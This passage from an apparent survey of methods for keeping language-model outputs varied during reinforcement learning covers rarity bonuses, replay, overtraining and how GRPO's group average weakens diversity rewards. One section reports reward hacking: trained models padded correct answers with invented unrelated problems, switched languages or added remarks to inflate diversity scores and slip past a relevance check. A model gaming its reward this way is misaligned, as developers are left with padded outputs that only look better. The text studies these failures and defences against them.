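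Maniparambil and colleagues freeze the comparison model because the target of a bonus based on the current model would shift during training. They expect it to drift towards what the model already does well, weakening the push for variety. But a frozen model can't account for repetition that develops during training. If every correct response comes to use the same once-rare method, the current model's probabilities would show that the method is now common, but the frozen model would still score it as surprising. Ranking the correct responses against one another removes any bonus they all share, but nothing then steers the model back towards the methods it has abandoned. Their full-scale experiment did not include a bonus based on the current model, so it doesn't show which choice is better.

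On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 problems, pass@32 was 23% after fine-tuning, 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 36% with the bonus. Pass@1 hardly changed, at 2.7%, 2.8% and 3.2%. The seven-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is suggestive but not conclusive. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 of the 25 problems that only one of the two models solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

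A classifier that labels reasoning steps suggested an explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut tentative ideas from 2.0 to 0.6 per response and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus fully restored backtracking and brought tentative ideas back to about 60% of their earlier level. On the 16 problems that only the bonus-trained model solved, sequences of such steps appeared in 3 of 24 successful attempts (12.5%) and 8 of 488 failed ones (1.6%), so they were much more common in successes but absent from most of them.

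The bonus also lowered accuracy on a bridge-building training puzzle from 79.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 46%, but raised it by 13 points on a pattern puzzle. The results come from a single base model.

### Softer penalties for unusual mistakes

A strict gate leaves the rewards of wrong answers unchanged, but GRPO also learns from them. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup adjust the credit for both correct and wrong answers in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (ExPPO, October 2026). They point out that GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same penalty, so repeated wrong answers receive a larger total penalty than rare ones, just as repeated correct answers receive more total credit.

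ExPPO first computes how improbable each response is per token, relative to its group, and converts this into a score u between −1 and 1. Positive scores mean rarer than average. It then adjusts the advantage A:

Â = A + λ|A|gu

The strength λ is at most 1. The factor g equals 1 − ρ for rare responses and ρ for common ones, where ρ is the share of correct answers in the group. The adjustment is always smaller than the advantage A, so a wrong answer can never gain a positive advantage by being unusual. A final rescaling keeps the total size of the group's advantages about the same.

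The table shows a group with two correct answers out of eight, before the rescaling, with λ = 0.5 and u = ±0.8.

| Answer | GRPO | ExPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, correct | +1.73 | +2.25 |
| Common, correct | +1.73 | +1.56 |
| Rare, wrong | −0.58 | −0.40 |
| Common, wrong | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When most attempts fail, ExPPO mainly protects rare responses, including rare failures. When most succeed, it mainly reduces the reward for common successes and increases the penalty for common failures. Unlike uniqueness-aware training, it penalizes unusual failures less than common ones. It also needs no judge model, but its measure of rarity still depends on wording.

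Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured the share of problems it solved within 4 to 16 attempts. On four mathematics tests, the model averaged 44.9% before training, 38.1% after GRPO and 46.1% after ExPPO. It averaged 37.8% with the rarity bonus from theorem proving and 43.7% with F-GRPO, which puts less weight on problems that the model mostly solves. ExPPO's lead over the original model is within the variation between repeated evaluations, and they trained this model only once with each method. They trained a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, three times with each method, and ExPPO scored highest on the mathematics tests, with 25.7% compared with 21.9% for the next best method.

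In a separate test, models had to give sets of coins that added up to a target sum, so a program could count the different correct answers. In 128 attempts per prompt, ExPPO found 4.17 on average, GRPO found 1.75, and REPO-R, which steers the model's entropy towards a set level, found 3.58. The chance that two correct answers differed was almost the same for ExPPO (56.3%) and REPO-R (56.1%). ExPPO found more different answers than REPO-R because it was correct about twice as often, rather than because its correct answers were more evenly spread.

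### ModeBench and replaying neglected solutions

A reward for rare answers, like selection from a candidate pool, can act only on answers the model still produces. As a solution becomes rarer, it appears in fewer groups, so the reward reinforces it less often when reinforcement is most needed.

d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the resulting loss with ModeBench, where a program identifies each different solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of task. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop came in Python programming. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, it did so on as few as 22.

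Their remedy stores one correct example of each solution type when the model first finds it. Training then adds a second loss to the ordinary one:

L_replay = −(1/|B|) Σ log π(e | x) / |e|

B is the set of stored examples for a problem, e is one of them, and |e| is its length in tokens. Every stored solution type counts equally, however often the model has found it. The ordinary reward stays the same. DIVE's growing pool also keeps old solutions, but DIVE selects among them by distance, while this method uses a program to determine which ones count as different.

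d'Aliberti and colleagues added replay to Dr. GRPO and to MaxRL, a method that gives more weight to problems the model seldom solves. They compared the two versions with eight other methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using five training runs each. The rivals included methods that reward diverse answers and one that replays past successes without balancing them. Averaged over the five tasks, both replay versions beat all eight on accuracy and on variety among correct answers. The MaxRL version raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and gave 1.9 times as many effective solution types. Some rivals did well on single tasks. GAPO, for example, reached 2.9 times its baseline's number of effective solution types on a meal-planning task, but it did not gain consistently elsewhere.

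Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model found them gave about the same average accuracy as replaying them equally. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from replay itself. Equal weighting accounts for part of the gain in variety, and in graph colouring it recovered about 0.6 more solution types per problem.

A stronger KL penalty can also preserve variety, but only the variety the starting model already had. On average, it reduced accuracy more than replay did at the same level of variety, though it did better on Python and meal planning, where the starting model's answers were already varied. Replay can store only solutions that the model finds at least once, and it requires a program that recognises different solutions, which stories and advice do not have. The comparison with other methods used a very small model, although replay alone also helped models with one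 and three billion parameters.

### Why pass@k falls at large k

Part of the damage may come from which problems a model trains on, not from how training divides credit among the answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a different team from DQO's, made this argument in June 2026. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, raising p slightly improves pass@k at the rate:

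k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For large k, this rate is close to zero once p is more than a few percent. Suppose a model gets one of eight training attempts at a problem right, and we estimate p as 1/8. Its pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. More training on the problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, this narrowing can also remove rare successes on other problems.

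One success in eight attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate, though. A problem that the model solves in 0.5% of attempts produces at least one success in eight about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The argument therefore holds for most, but not all, problems with an observed success.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed in all 256 attempts on a larger number that the starting model had solved.

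The next experiment trained the model only on problems it had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder tests, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of failures. This experiment instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting an average, so the model became less likely to repeat the wrong answers it had sampled.

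Bonuses for rare correct answers add no reward on problems where no sampled answer is correct. If the overtraining account is right, such bonuses raise pass@k at large k mainly by limiting the loss of variety from training on problems the model already solves, or by strengthening methods that carry over to problems it doesn't.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy that weights each problem by the expected gain in pass@k from further training on it, allowing for uncertainty about p. In their main setting, with k = 16, the weights are about 6.0 for a problem with no successes in eight attempts, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more successes produce no update. The table gives some of the results.

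| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | Pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted by expected gain | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The weighted version scored one or two points lower than GRPO on pass@1 but avoided GRPO's loss at 256 attempts. Its gain over the starting model on AIME was three problems out of 30, and on the other two tests its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the starting model's. Stopping an existing method after five passes instead of 20 also recovered part of that method's loss.

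## How comparison within a group can cancel a diversity reward

DARLING, DQO and many similar methods score each response partly by how much it differs from the others in its group. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (November 2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this subtraction changes what the model learns to maximise. With two responses per prompt, it can remove the diversity bonus entirely.

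### Why the group average is usually harmless

Let s(y) be the direction of change in the model's weights that most increases the log-probability of response y. For K responses with rewards r₁ to r_K and average r̄, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation moves the weights in this direction:

Σ (rₖ − r̄) s(yₖ)

Probabilities always sum to 1, so s(y) averages to zero over the model's own responses. Subtracting a number from rₖ therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as that number doesn't depend on yₖ. When each reward depends only on its own response, the groupmates' rewards meet this condition, and subtracting their average only makes the update less noisy. (r̄ also includes rₖ itself, but that just shrinks the update by a factor of (K − 1)/K.)

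*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) concerns a different bias. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and on hard problems the average success rate in those groups is higher than the model's true rate. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, mixed groups of eight responses have an average success rate of about 18%. The average across all groups is still 10%.

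### When one response changes another's reward

A diversity reward breaks the condition because yₖ affects its groupmates' scores. Gao and colleagues separate two effects of a response y:

- own(y) is the reward that y can expect for itself.
- ext(y) is the total reward that its groupmates can expect when y is in the group.

GRPO's advantage can be rewritten as:

rₖ − r̄ = ((K − 1)/K) × [rₖ − (sum of groupmates' rewards)/(K − 1)]

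Averaged over all possible groupmates, the bracket becomes own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). Apart from its size, the average update is therefore:

g = E[(own(y) + α ext(y)) s(y)], with α = −1/(K − 1)

If the goal is to raise the group's average reward, the true gradient has α = +1, because making y more likely changes y's own reward and its groupmates' rewards, and both changes count in full. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that needs no group average, has α = 0. For ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y, so α makes no difference.

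Because α is negative in GRPO, a response loses credit for raising the scores of the others in its group. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, because each response is rewarded by the amount its score exceeds the others', and these rewards sum to zero. A developer might reasonably want α = 0, which rewards each response for its own score and ignores its effect on the rest. But a developer who adds a diversity bonus would not want a response to lose credit for making the others more distinctive.

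### How much of the bonus survives

Suppose the reward is a quality score f(y) plus λ times the response's average distance from its groupmates. Distance is mutual, so a response that is far from the others raises their scores too. If Φ(y) is its expected distance from a groupmate, it earns λΦ(y) itself and adds λΦ(y)/(K − 1) to each of the K − 1 others, which is another λΦ(y) in total. The update then follows:

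f(y) + (1 + α) λΦ(y)

The true gradient gives the distance term a weight of 2, while GRPO gives it (K − 2)/(K − 1). GRPO therefore keeps this fraction of the bonus:

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The fraction is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It gets closer to one half as the group grows but never reaches it.

A diversity reward cancels when a group contains only two responses and they are of equal quality. In their chat experiment, Gao and colleagues use the reward q(1 + λD), where q is quality, D is average distance from the other responses in the group, and λ = 2. Two completely different answers of quality 0.8 (D = 1) each receive 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while two identical answers of the same quality (D = 0) each receive 0.8. The rewards within each pair are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn to favor the varied pair.

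If the qualities differ, the bonus does harm. The better response's advantage is:

½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

Here d is the distance between the two responses. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the weaker response gets −0.05 if it repeats the other's idea and −0.15 if it is completely different. A larger λ increases the penalty for a different answer. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with two responses it leaves only the sign of the quality difference.

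### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group:

Aₖ = R(group) − (K/(K − 1)) × R(group without yₖ)

R is the total reward of a set, with all distances recomputed as if that set were the whole group. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the missing response. The subtracted term uses only the groupmates, so it doesn't depend on yₖ and doesn't change the average update. The remaining term is the group's total reward, which gives own(y) and ext(y) equal weight, so the estimate is unbiased.

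The table shows both formulas applied to a group of four responses, using the additive bonus with λ = 0.3. Three give the same answer, and the fourth is completely different but of lower quality.

| Response | Quality | Reward | GRPO advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer (three copies) | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.025 | −0.1 |
| Different answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.075 | +0.3 |

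Team-GRPO raises the probability of the different but weaker answer, whereas GRPO makes the common answer more likely. If the model has only these two answers to choose from, the average group reward is highest when it gives the weaker one 25% of the time, but GRPO with four responses pushes that share to zero.

For rewards based on pairwise distances, the recalculation needs only arithmetic on distances the developer already has. A judge that scores whole sets would need K extra calls per group. Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier than RLOO's. In one exact calculation, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of 4, 8 and 16, and 5.3 times as high for groups of 3.

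With only two responses, removing one leaves nothing to measure distance from, so Team-GRPO subtracts an estimate of the pair's expected total, based on the other response and the rest of the batch. If typical pairs are 0.5 apart, the expected total for two answers of quality 0.8 is 3.2. Two different answers of that quality total 4.8 and get an advantage of +1.6 each, while two copies total 1.6 and get −1.6 each.

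### When a larger bonus is enough

A developer using an additive bonus based on mutual distance can keep GRPO and multiply λ by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2). The multiplier is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the example above, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.9 gives GRPO advantages of −0.075 and +0.225, exactly three quarters of Team-GRPO's. No multiplier works for groups of two, because GRPO gives the bonus zero weight there.

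Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a related fix in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*. A single diversity score shared by the whole group disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average, so they score each response by its average distance from the others. They standardise these scores within the group, separately from the task reward, and add them to the advantage. This sets the size of the diversity signal directly, so the weakening that Gao and colleagues describe matters less. On simulated household tasks, the variety of places that successful agents visited rose from 0.086 to 0.132 on the paper's measure, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%.

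A reward that multiplies quality by distance is harder to fix. The distance between a good response and a poor one adds more to the good one's reward, so the two no longer gain equally. Using graded quality scores and embedding distances, Gao and colleagues calculated that GRPO with the best λ they tried could reach an average of 11% of Team-GRPO's group reward for two responses, 89% for four and 96% for eight.

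### Tests on a nine-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts with four options, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. Each response also received a bonus equal to the share of other responses in its group that gave a different option. The table gives the probabilities after 500 training steps.

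| Training | Responses per prompt | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, bonus tripled | 4 | 53.8% | 28.6% | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 54.1% | 28.5% | 13.6% | 3.8% |

These probabilities closely match the calculated end points. With two responses, GRPO chose the best option every time, even when the researchers multiplied the bonus by five. Team-GRPO maximises the reward as written, which has no quality bar, so the model gives a worthless option almost 4% of the time. Correcting the update makes it more important to exclude bad answers from the bonus.

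GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries, provides a more realistic test. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and its answers should match that country's distribution. Each response earns twice the share of people who gave that answer, minus the share of the other responses in its group that gave it. With two responses, GRPO cancels the penalty for agreeing, so the best strategy is to always give the majority answer. If people split 60–40, the model's answers are calculated to end up at 100–0 with two responses per group, 80–20 with four and 73–27 with eight.

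The table gives the squared error on 510 questions that the model had not seen in training. The error was 0.20 before training.

| Training | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| REINFORCE | 0.13 | same average update | same average update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The model trained by GRPO with groups of two responses ended further from human opinion than the untrained model. On 97% of test items, at least nine in ten of the trained model's samples gave the same answer.

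Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) had already found a special case of the problem in September, in *Sample What You Say*. Their reward doubles the penalty for matching another response in the group, which gives the correct gradient before GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. They proved that the subtraction adds a push towards fewer answers, with a weight of 1/K. With the groups of 64 they used, this push moves the end point of training by at most 1.6 percentage points of probability. In Gao and colleagues' survey test, the same method had an error of 0.10 with groups of four but matched Team-GRPO with groups of eight.

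For open-ended prompts, Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 WildChat conversations with the reward q(1 + 2D) and tested on 400 NoveltyBench prompts. The last column is the average quality of a single response, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | Responses per prompt | Distinct count | Utility | Quality of one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
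| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO | 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO's single responses were somewhat worse than GRPO's, but it kept the variety that GRPO lost. It added little to the variety the model had before training, so most of its gain in utility over the starting model comes from better answers. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 grouped and scored the responses instead, Team-GRPO again had a higher distinct count and higher utility than GRPO.

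With two responses, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered GRPO's distinct count from 3.19 to 2.65, as the formula for unequal qualities suggests. The reported runs with eight responses all use λ = 2, so they don't show whether a larger bonus would have closed most of the gap.

### Why DARLING still improved variety

DARLING uses GRPO's group average and a reward that depends on the group, yet it kept the variety that quality-only GRPO removed. This is consistent with the identity because Li and colleagues used eight responses per prompt and compared DARLING with a reward that had no diversity term, and keeping part of a bonus can be much better than having none. For a reward that multiplies quality by a same-meaning judgement, Gao and colleagues calculated that GRPO with eight responses reaches 93% of Team-GRPO's group reward, even without adjusting the bonus.

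The two reward formulas also differ in how they treat quality. Gao and colleagues' q(1 + 2D) still rewards quality when D is zero, and that reward can outweigh a weakened diversity bonus. DARLING's q × D has no separate quality term. The table shows the share of the better answer once training settles, calculated from the α identity for a model that chooses between two answers, of quality 0.8 and 0.7, in groups of eight.

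| Reward | Distance between the answers | Best for the group | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| q × D | 1 | 50% | 54% |
| q × D | 0.2 | 50% | 54% |
| q(1 + 2D) | 1 | 52% | 58% |
| q(1 + 2D) | 0.2 | 58% | 74% |

Shrinking every distance doesn't change the balance under DARLING's reward, but it makes GRPO's error under q(1 + 2D) much larger. DARLING's classifier gives distances of 0 or 1, whereas Gao and colleagues used embedding distances, which averaged about 0.15 to 0.25 in their two-response groups at λ = 2. The form of the reward and the scale of the distances could therefore explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

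Other differences make a direct comparison impossible. Li and colleagues trained a different model, with a small KL penalty and a classifier closely related to the benchmark's, while Gao and colleagues used LoRA and no penalty. Training with DARLING's exact reward and Team-GRPO's advantages, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the group average reduces variety.

An independent test gives mixed support. *Creative Priming* trained Qwen3-8B with eight responses per prompt and counted distinct answers among 64 samples. DARLING raised the count only from 18.1 to 20.5, a difference within the uncertainty. Multiplying quality by embedding distance, also with GRPO, raised it to 37.1.

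The quality score in that second reward works almost like a quality bar. It rises from near 0 to near 1 around a reward-model score of −5, while Gao and colleagues centred their scale for the same reward model at 12.7, based on their starting model's outputs. Most ordinary responses therefore probably had a quality close to 1, so the reward depended mainly on distance. When qualities are equal, the distance between two responses again counts equally for both, and with no separate quality term, comparison with the group average weakens the update without changing its direction.

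When the researchers added a reward for differing from the original model's answers, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 responses lowered the distinct count from 33.4 to 24.5. The group average can't explain this fall, because the fraction of a pairwise bonus that GRPO keeps rises from 0.43 to 0.49 with the same increase in group size.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a method called MoDA, which gives each of the six responses in a group a different numbered role and adds a diversity bonus only for responses above a quality bar. In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. The α identity assumes that all responses in a group come from the same distribution, so it doesn't directly apply when each role can learn its own answers.

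### Why preference pairs avoid the problem

DivPO also compares responses within a pool, but it uses the diversity score only to choose the pair of responses. Adding the same amount to every score, or halving every score, doesn't change which pair it chooses, and the DPO loss doesn't subtract a group average. If three valid characters are named Astrid and one is named Tomas, a word-frequency criterion applied to names chooses Tomas and rejects one of the Astrids, however small the difference in their scores.

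Preference pairs are also meant to make responses compete. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO does not weaken a reward based on how often a response beats others in its group, because every win is another response's loss and so the total is fixed. GRPO strengthens such a reward by a factor of K/(K − 1). A diversity bonus has no fixed total, because two responses can both gain by becoming less alike.

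Selection has its own limits. In a pool of two responses, each is equally far from the other, so a distance criterion can't choose between them, although a criterion based on the model's probabilities still can. Such ties are unlikely to matter in the pools of 16 to 100 responses that Lanchantin and colleagues used in their offline experiments. Selection also discards the size of the difference, so a response that is slightly rarer than the next candidate gets the same place in a pair as one that is a thousand times rarer.

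## How the diversity criterion itself gets exploited

A diversity bonus that still has an effect after responses are compared within their group can train the wrong behaviour. Over the course of training, the model may learn to make changes that raise the diversity score but are useless to a reader, such as adding unrelated text after the answer. Selecting for novelty can also favour false passes, which are bad responses that clear the quality bar by mistake. This can spoil even the first pool a developer samples, before the model has learned to exploit the bonus.

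### Unrelated problems after a correct answer

Chen and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with DQO and judged quality only by the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem, state the answer where it would be checked, and then keep writing, which made its responses differ in worthless ways. In one response, it correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then poses a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and starts to solve it.

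Correct solutions to a school arithmetic problem are much alike, so their embeddings lie close together and the solutions receive little diversity reward. Finding another valid method is hard, and many problems have only one that anyone would use. Adding text about a different problem is an easier way to raise the reward, because it moves the embedding a long way without affecting the quality check.

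The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the response's, so that irrelevant text would score lower. But similarity is only a proxy for relevance, and the model exploited it too. After correctly adding up Bobby's lunches and breaks, it made up a problem about how long Bobby walks his dog and solved that as well. The new problem shares a name and a style with the prompt, which keeps the similarity high, but it is as useless to the reader as the powers of 5.

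### Other languages and remarks about difficulty

Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced DARLING's same-meaning classifier with a count of four-word runs that no other response in the group contained. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, multiplying this count by a verifier's score of 0 or 1. The model often switched to another language or added reflections on the problem. In one sample, it gave its final answer and then discussed which part felt fuzzy, what it had learned, and how hard the problem would be in a timed competition.

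A model can increase its diversity reward by adding remarks to a solution without changing the mathematics. Suppose a solution contains 200 four-word runs, 40% of which appear in no other response, giving it a diversity score of 0.40. If the model adds remarks containing another 200 runs, 95% of them unique, the score rises to 0.675 and the reward increases by more than two thirds.

The table gives average results on the four sets of competition problems.

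| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.32% | 50.17% |
| GRPO | 23.40% | 53.42% |
| Quality × unique four-word runs | 22.49% | 54.46% |
| Quality × same-meaning classifier | 26.91% | 61.04% |

The n-gram reward scored 0.9 points lower than GRPO at pass@1 and a point higher at pass@128. Three of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so neither difference means much. The model's irrelevant text is better evidence of exploitation than its accuracy. Still, accuracy could have been higher, since the classifier beat the n-gram score by 4.4 points at pass@1 and 6.6 at pass@128.

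With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, this reward gives no credit for diversity to responses that fail, but the model still learned to exploit the diversity score.

Simpler diversity measures can also steer the model despite a quality gate. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a bonus for correct responses whose length differs from the average. Average length rose to between 1,500 and 2,500, compared with about 1,000 without the bonus. The bonus rewards both shorter and longer responses, but a correct solution can only get so short, which probably explains the increase. The researchers count this as a success because responses became short and uniform without the bonus, but that doesn't establish whether the extra length contains better reasoning. DivPO's answers on AlpacaEval also nearly doubled in length at its loosest quality bar, though the cause is less clear.

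### Why novelty can favour false passes

Suppose 60 responses clear the quality bar, but 3 of them are bad and passed by mistake. Picking one at random gives a bad response 5% of the time. Assume that novelty scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for good and bad responses, and that the bad ones average two standard deviations higher. Picking the most novel response then gives a bad one about 73% of the time.

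These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how unusual the false passes are:

| Average novelty of false passes, relative to good responses | Chance that the most novel response is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.3% |
| The same | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 30% |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 73% |

The first row describes a model that habitually makes one mistake the verifier misses. Responses with that mistake resemble one another, so selecting for novelty avoids them. Selecting for novelty is dangerous when the errors differ from one another.

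A more accurate bar helps less than we might expect. If it left one false pass among the 60 instead of three, a random choice would be bad 1.7% of the time, a third as often as before. Choosing the most novel response would still give a bad one 39% of the time if the bad response again averaged two standard deviations higher in novelty.

Methods that train on one selected response per prompt are the most vulnerable to bad responses that pass the quality bar and score high on diversity. Rewarding every passing response reduces their influence. For example, if 3 of 60 passing responses are bad, each has twice the diversity score of a good response, and reward is proportional to that score, the 3 bad responses receive 9.5% of the total reward.

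### Are rare passing answers worse?

The closest evidence comes from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science. Its developers read one sampled solution to each of 100 questions from the MATH dataset and estimated that 8% of the solutions with the right final answer had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. They then examined questions where the most common answer was wrong and only one of 256 samples had the right answer. About 30% of those right answers came from flawed reasoning.

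This fits the worry about rare answers, but difficulty could explain it equally well. The rate was also 30% on the hardest of the five levels in the first sample, though this is based on at most 20 solutions. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 0.5% of attempts at any problem. If it solves an easy problem soundly in 49.5% of attempts and a hard one in 0.5%, faulty reasoning produces 1% of its passing responses to the easy problem and half of those to the hard one. The pattern could therefore appear even if unusual solutions were no worse than common solutions to the same problem.

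When only one response passes, a diversity criterion cannot affect which response is selected. The Minerva result is therefore more relevant to methods that give extra weight to problems the model seldom solves, such as weighting by expected gain in pass@k. A final-answer check is least reliable on those problems.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 extreme cases, questions on which a baseline model reached the right final answer at least once in 32 attempts but only through false passes. No method of selecting among those correct answers could have found a good solution. Leading models of the time also gave false passes on these questions, at rates from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. Since several models gave false passes on the same questions, some false passes may be common errors that novelty selection would not favour.

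Some researchers assume that rarity is a warning sign. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a method that compares many attempts at a question, keeps the reasoning steps that many of them share, and filters out those that few share. This is the opposite of selecting for novelty, and like DIVE's outlier filter, it risks removing rare good methods along with one-off mistakes.

None of these studies measures what matters for selection, which is how often the most novel of many passing responses is wrong compared with a random passing one. A developer could measure this by checking 100 selected responses and 100 random passing ones by hand. That many would clearly show a rise in the error rate from 5% to 20%.

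### Which defences address which problem

| Defence | Worthless difference | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole response | Removes padding that the judge penalises | Removes errors that the judge finds |
| Bonus only for correct answers | Discourages rambling wrong answers, but not padded right ones | No protection |
| Cap on the bonus | Ends the reward for extreme strangeness | Little protection |
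| Semantic measure of difference | Reduces the reward for rewording | No protection |
| Outlier removal | Removes isolated oddities, but not habits | Removes isolated errors, along with rare good methods |
| Random choice among survivors | Leaves no diversity score to exploit | Keeps them at their rate in the pool |

**Judging the whole response** is the only one of these that can improve the quality bar itself. Chen and colleagues replaced the final-answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response, and the padding stopped. Raising the diversity weight from 1 to 5 then did no harm, and pass@1 on GSM8K was 77.7% compared with 76.3%. But pass@1 fell to 63.5% when they used a weight of 2 and cut the identity-matrix safeguard to a tenth of its usual size. A reward model prevents padding only while its penalty for padding outweighs the diversity reward that padding earns.

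Catching false passes is harder, because the judge has to find a flaw in reasoning that reaches the correct answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models were of limited use for this, so the researchers also relied on human readers, who looked for faults such as a skipped essential step. Current models are much stronger at mathematics and should catch more. A formal proof checker, as used in the work on rewarding unlikely Lean proofs, avoids the problem almost entirely, but a model could still pad a valid proof with unnecessary steps.

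### DIVER: a capped bonus for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, combine two of these defences. (They are a different team from the one that proposed rewarding rare strategies.) Their method, DIVER, adds a small bonus to the verifier's reward:

reward = 1 + λ · min(d, 0.65) for a correct response, otherwise 0

The weight λ starts at 0.1 and falls during training, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065. The score d has two versions. The first measures how little a response's wording overlaps, on average, with each of the other seven responses in its group. The second is the share of the response's formulas that appear in none of those seven.

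The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared DIVER with GRPO and two methods meant to encourage exploration. The table gives average scores with the two versions of d combined. The other subjects are general science and knowledge tests.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| GRPO | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Entropy control | 41.8 | 56.0 |
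| Training on pass@k | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| DIVER | 43.1 | 58.8 |

With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, DIVER solved 26 of 30 problems, compared with 23 for GRPO and 24 for the model before training.

The most useful experiment for judging the defences varied which responses could receive the diversity bonus. When the team rewarded diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, answers became extremely long and test scores fell sharply. A length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding only correct responses avoided both problems.

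Such a small bonus can probably do so much damage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. If all eight attempts are wrong and every response can earn the bonus, the only differences in reward come from diversity, and the division makes them count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

Restricting the bonus to correct responses removes this effect from groups of failures but leaves it in groups where every attempt succeeds. A small λ therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect. Leaving out groups where every attempt succeeds, as the Lean researchers did, would remove the remaining effect.

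All responses above the limit of 0.65 get the same bonus, so making a response even stranger doesn't increase it. The frozen-reference bonus for reasoning models has a similar limit, at two standard deviations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues did not test their limit separately, so the experiment supports the correctness condition but doesn't show how much the limit adds.

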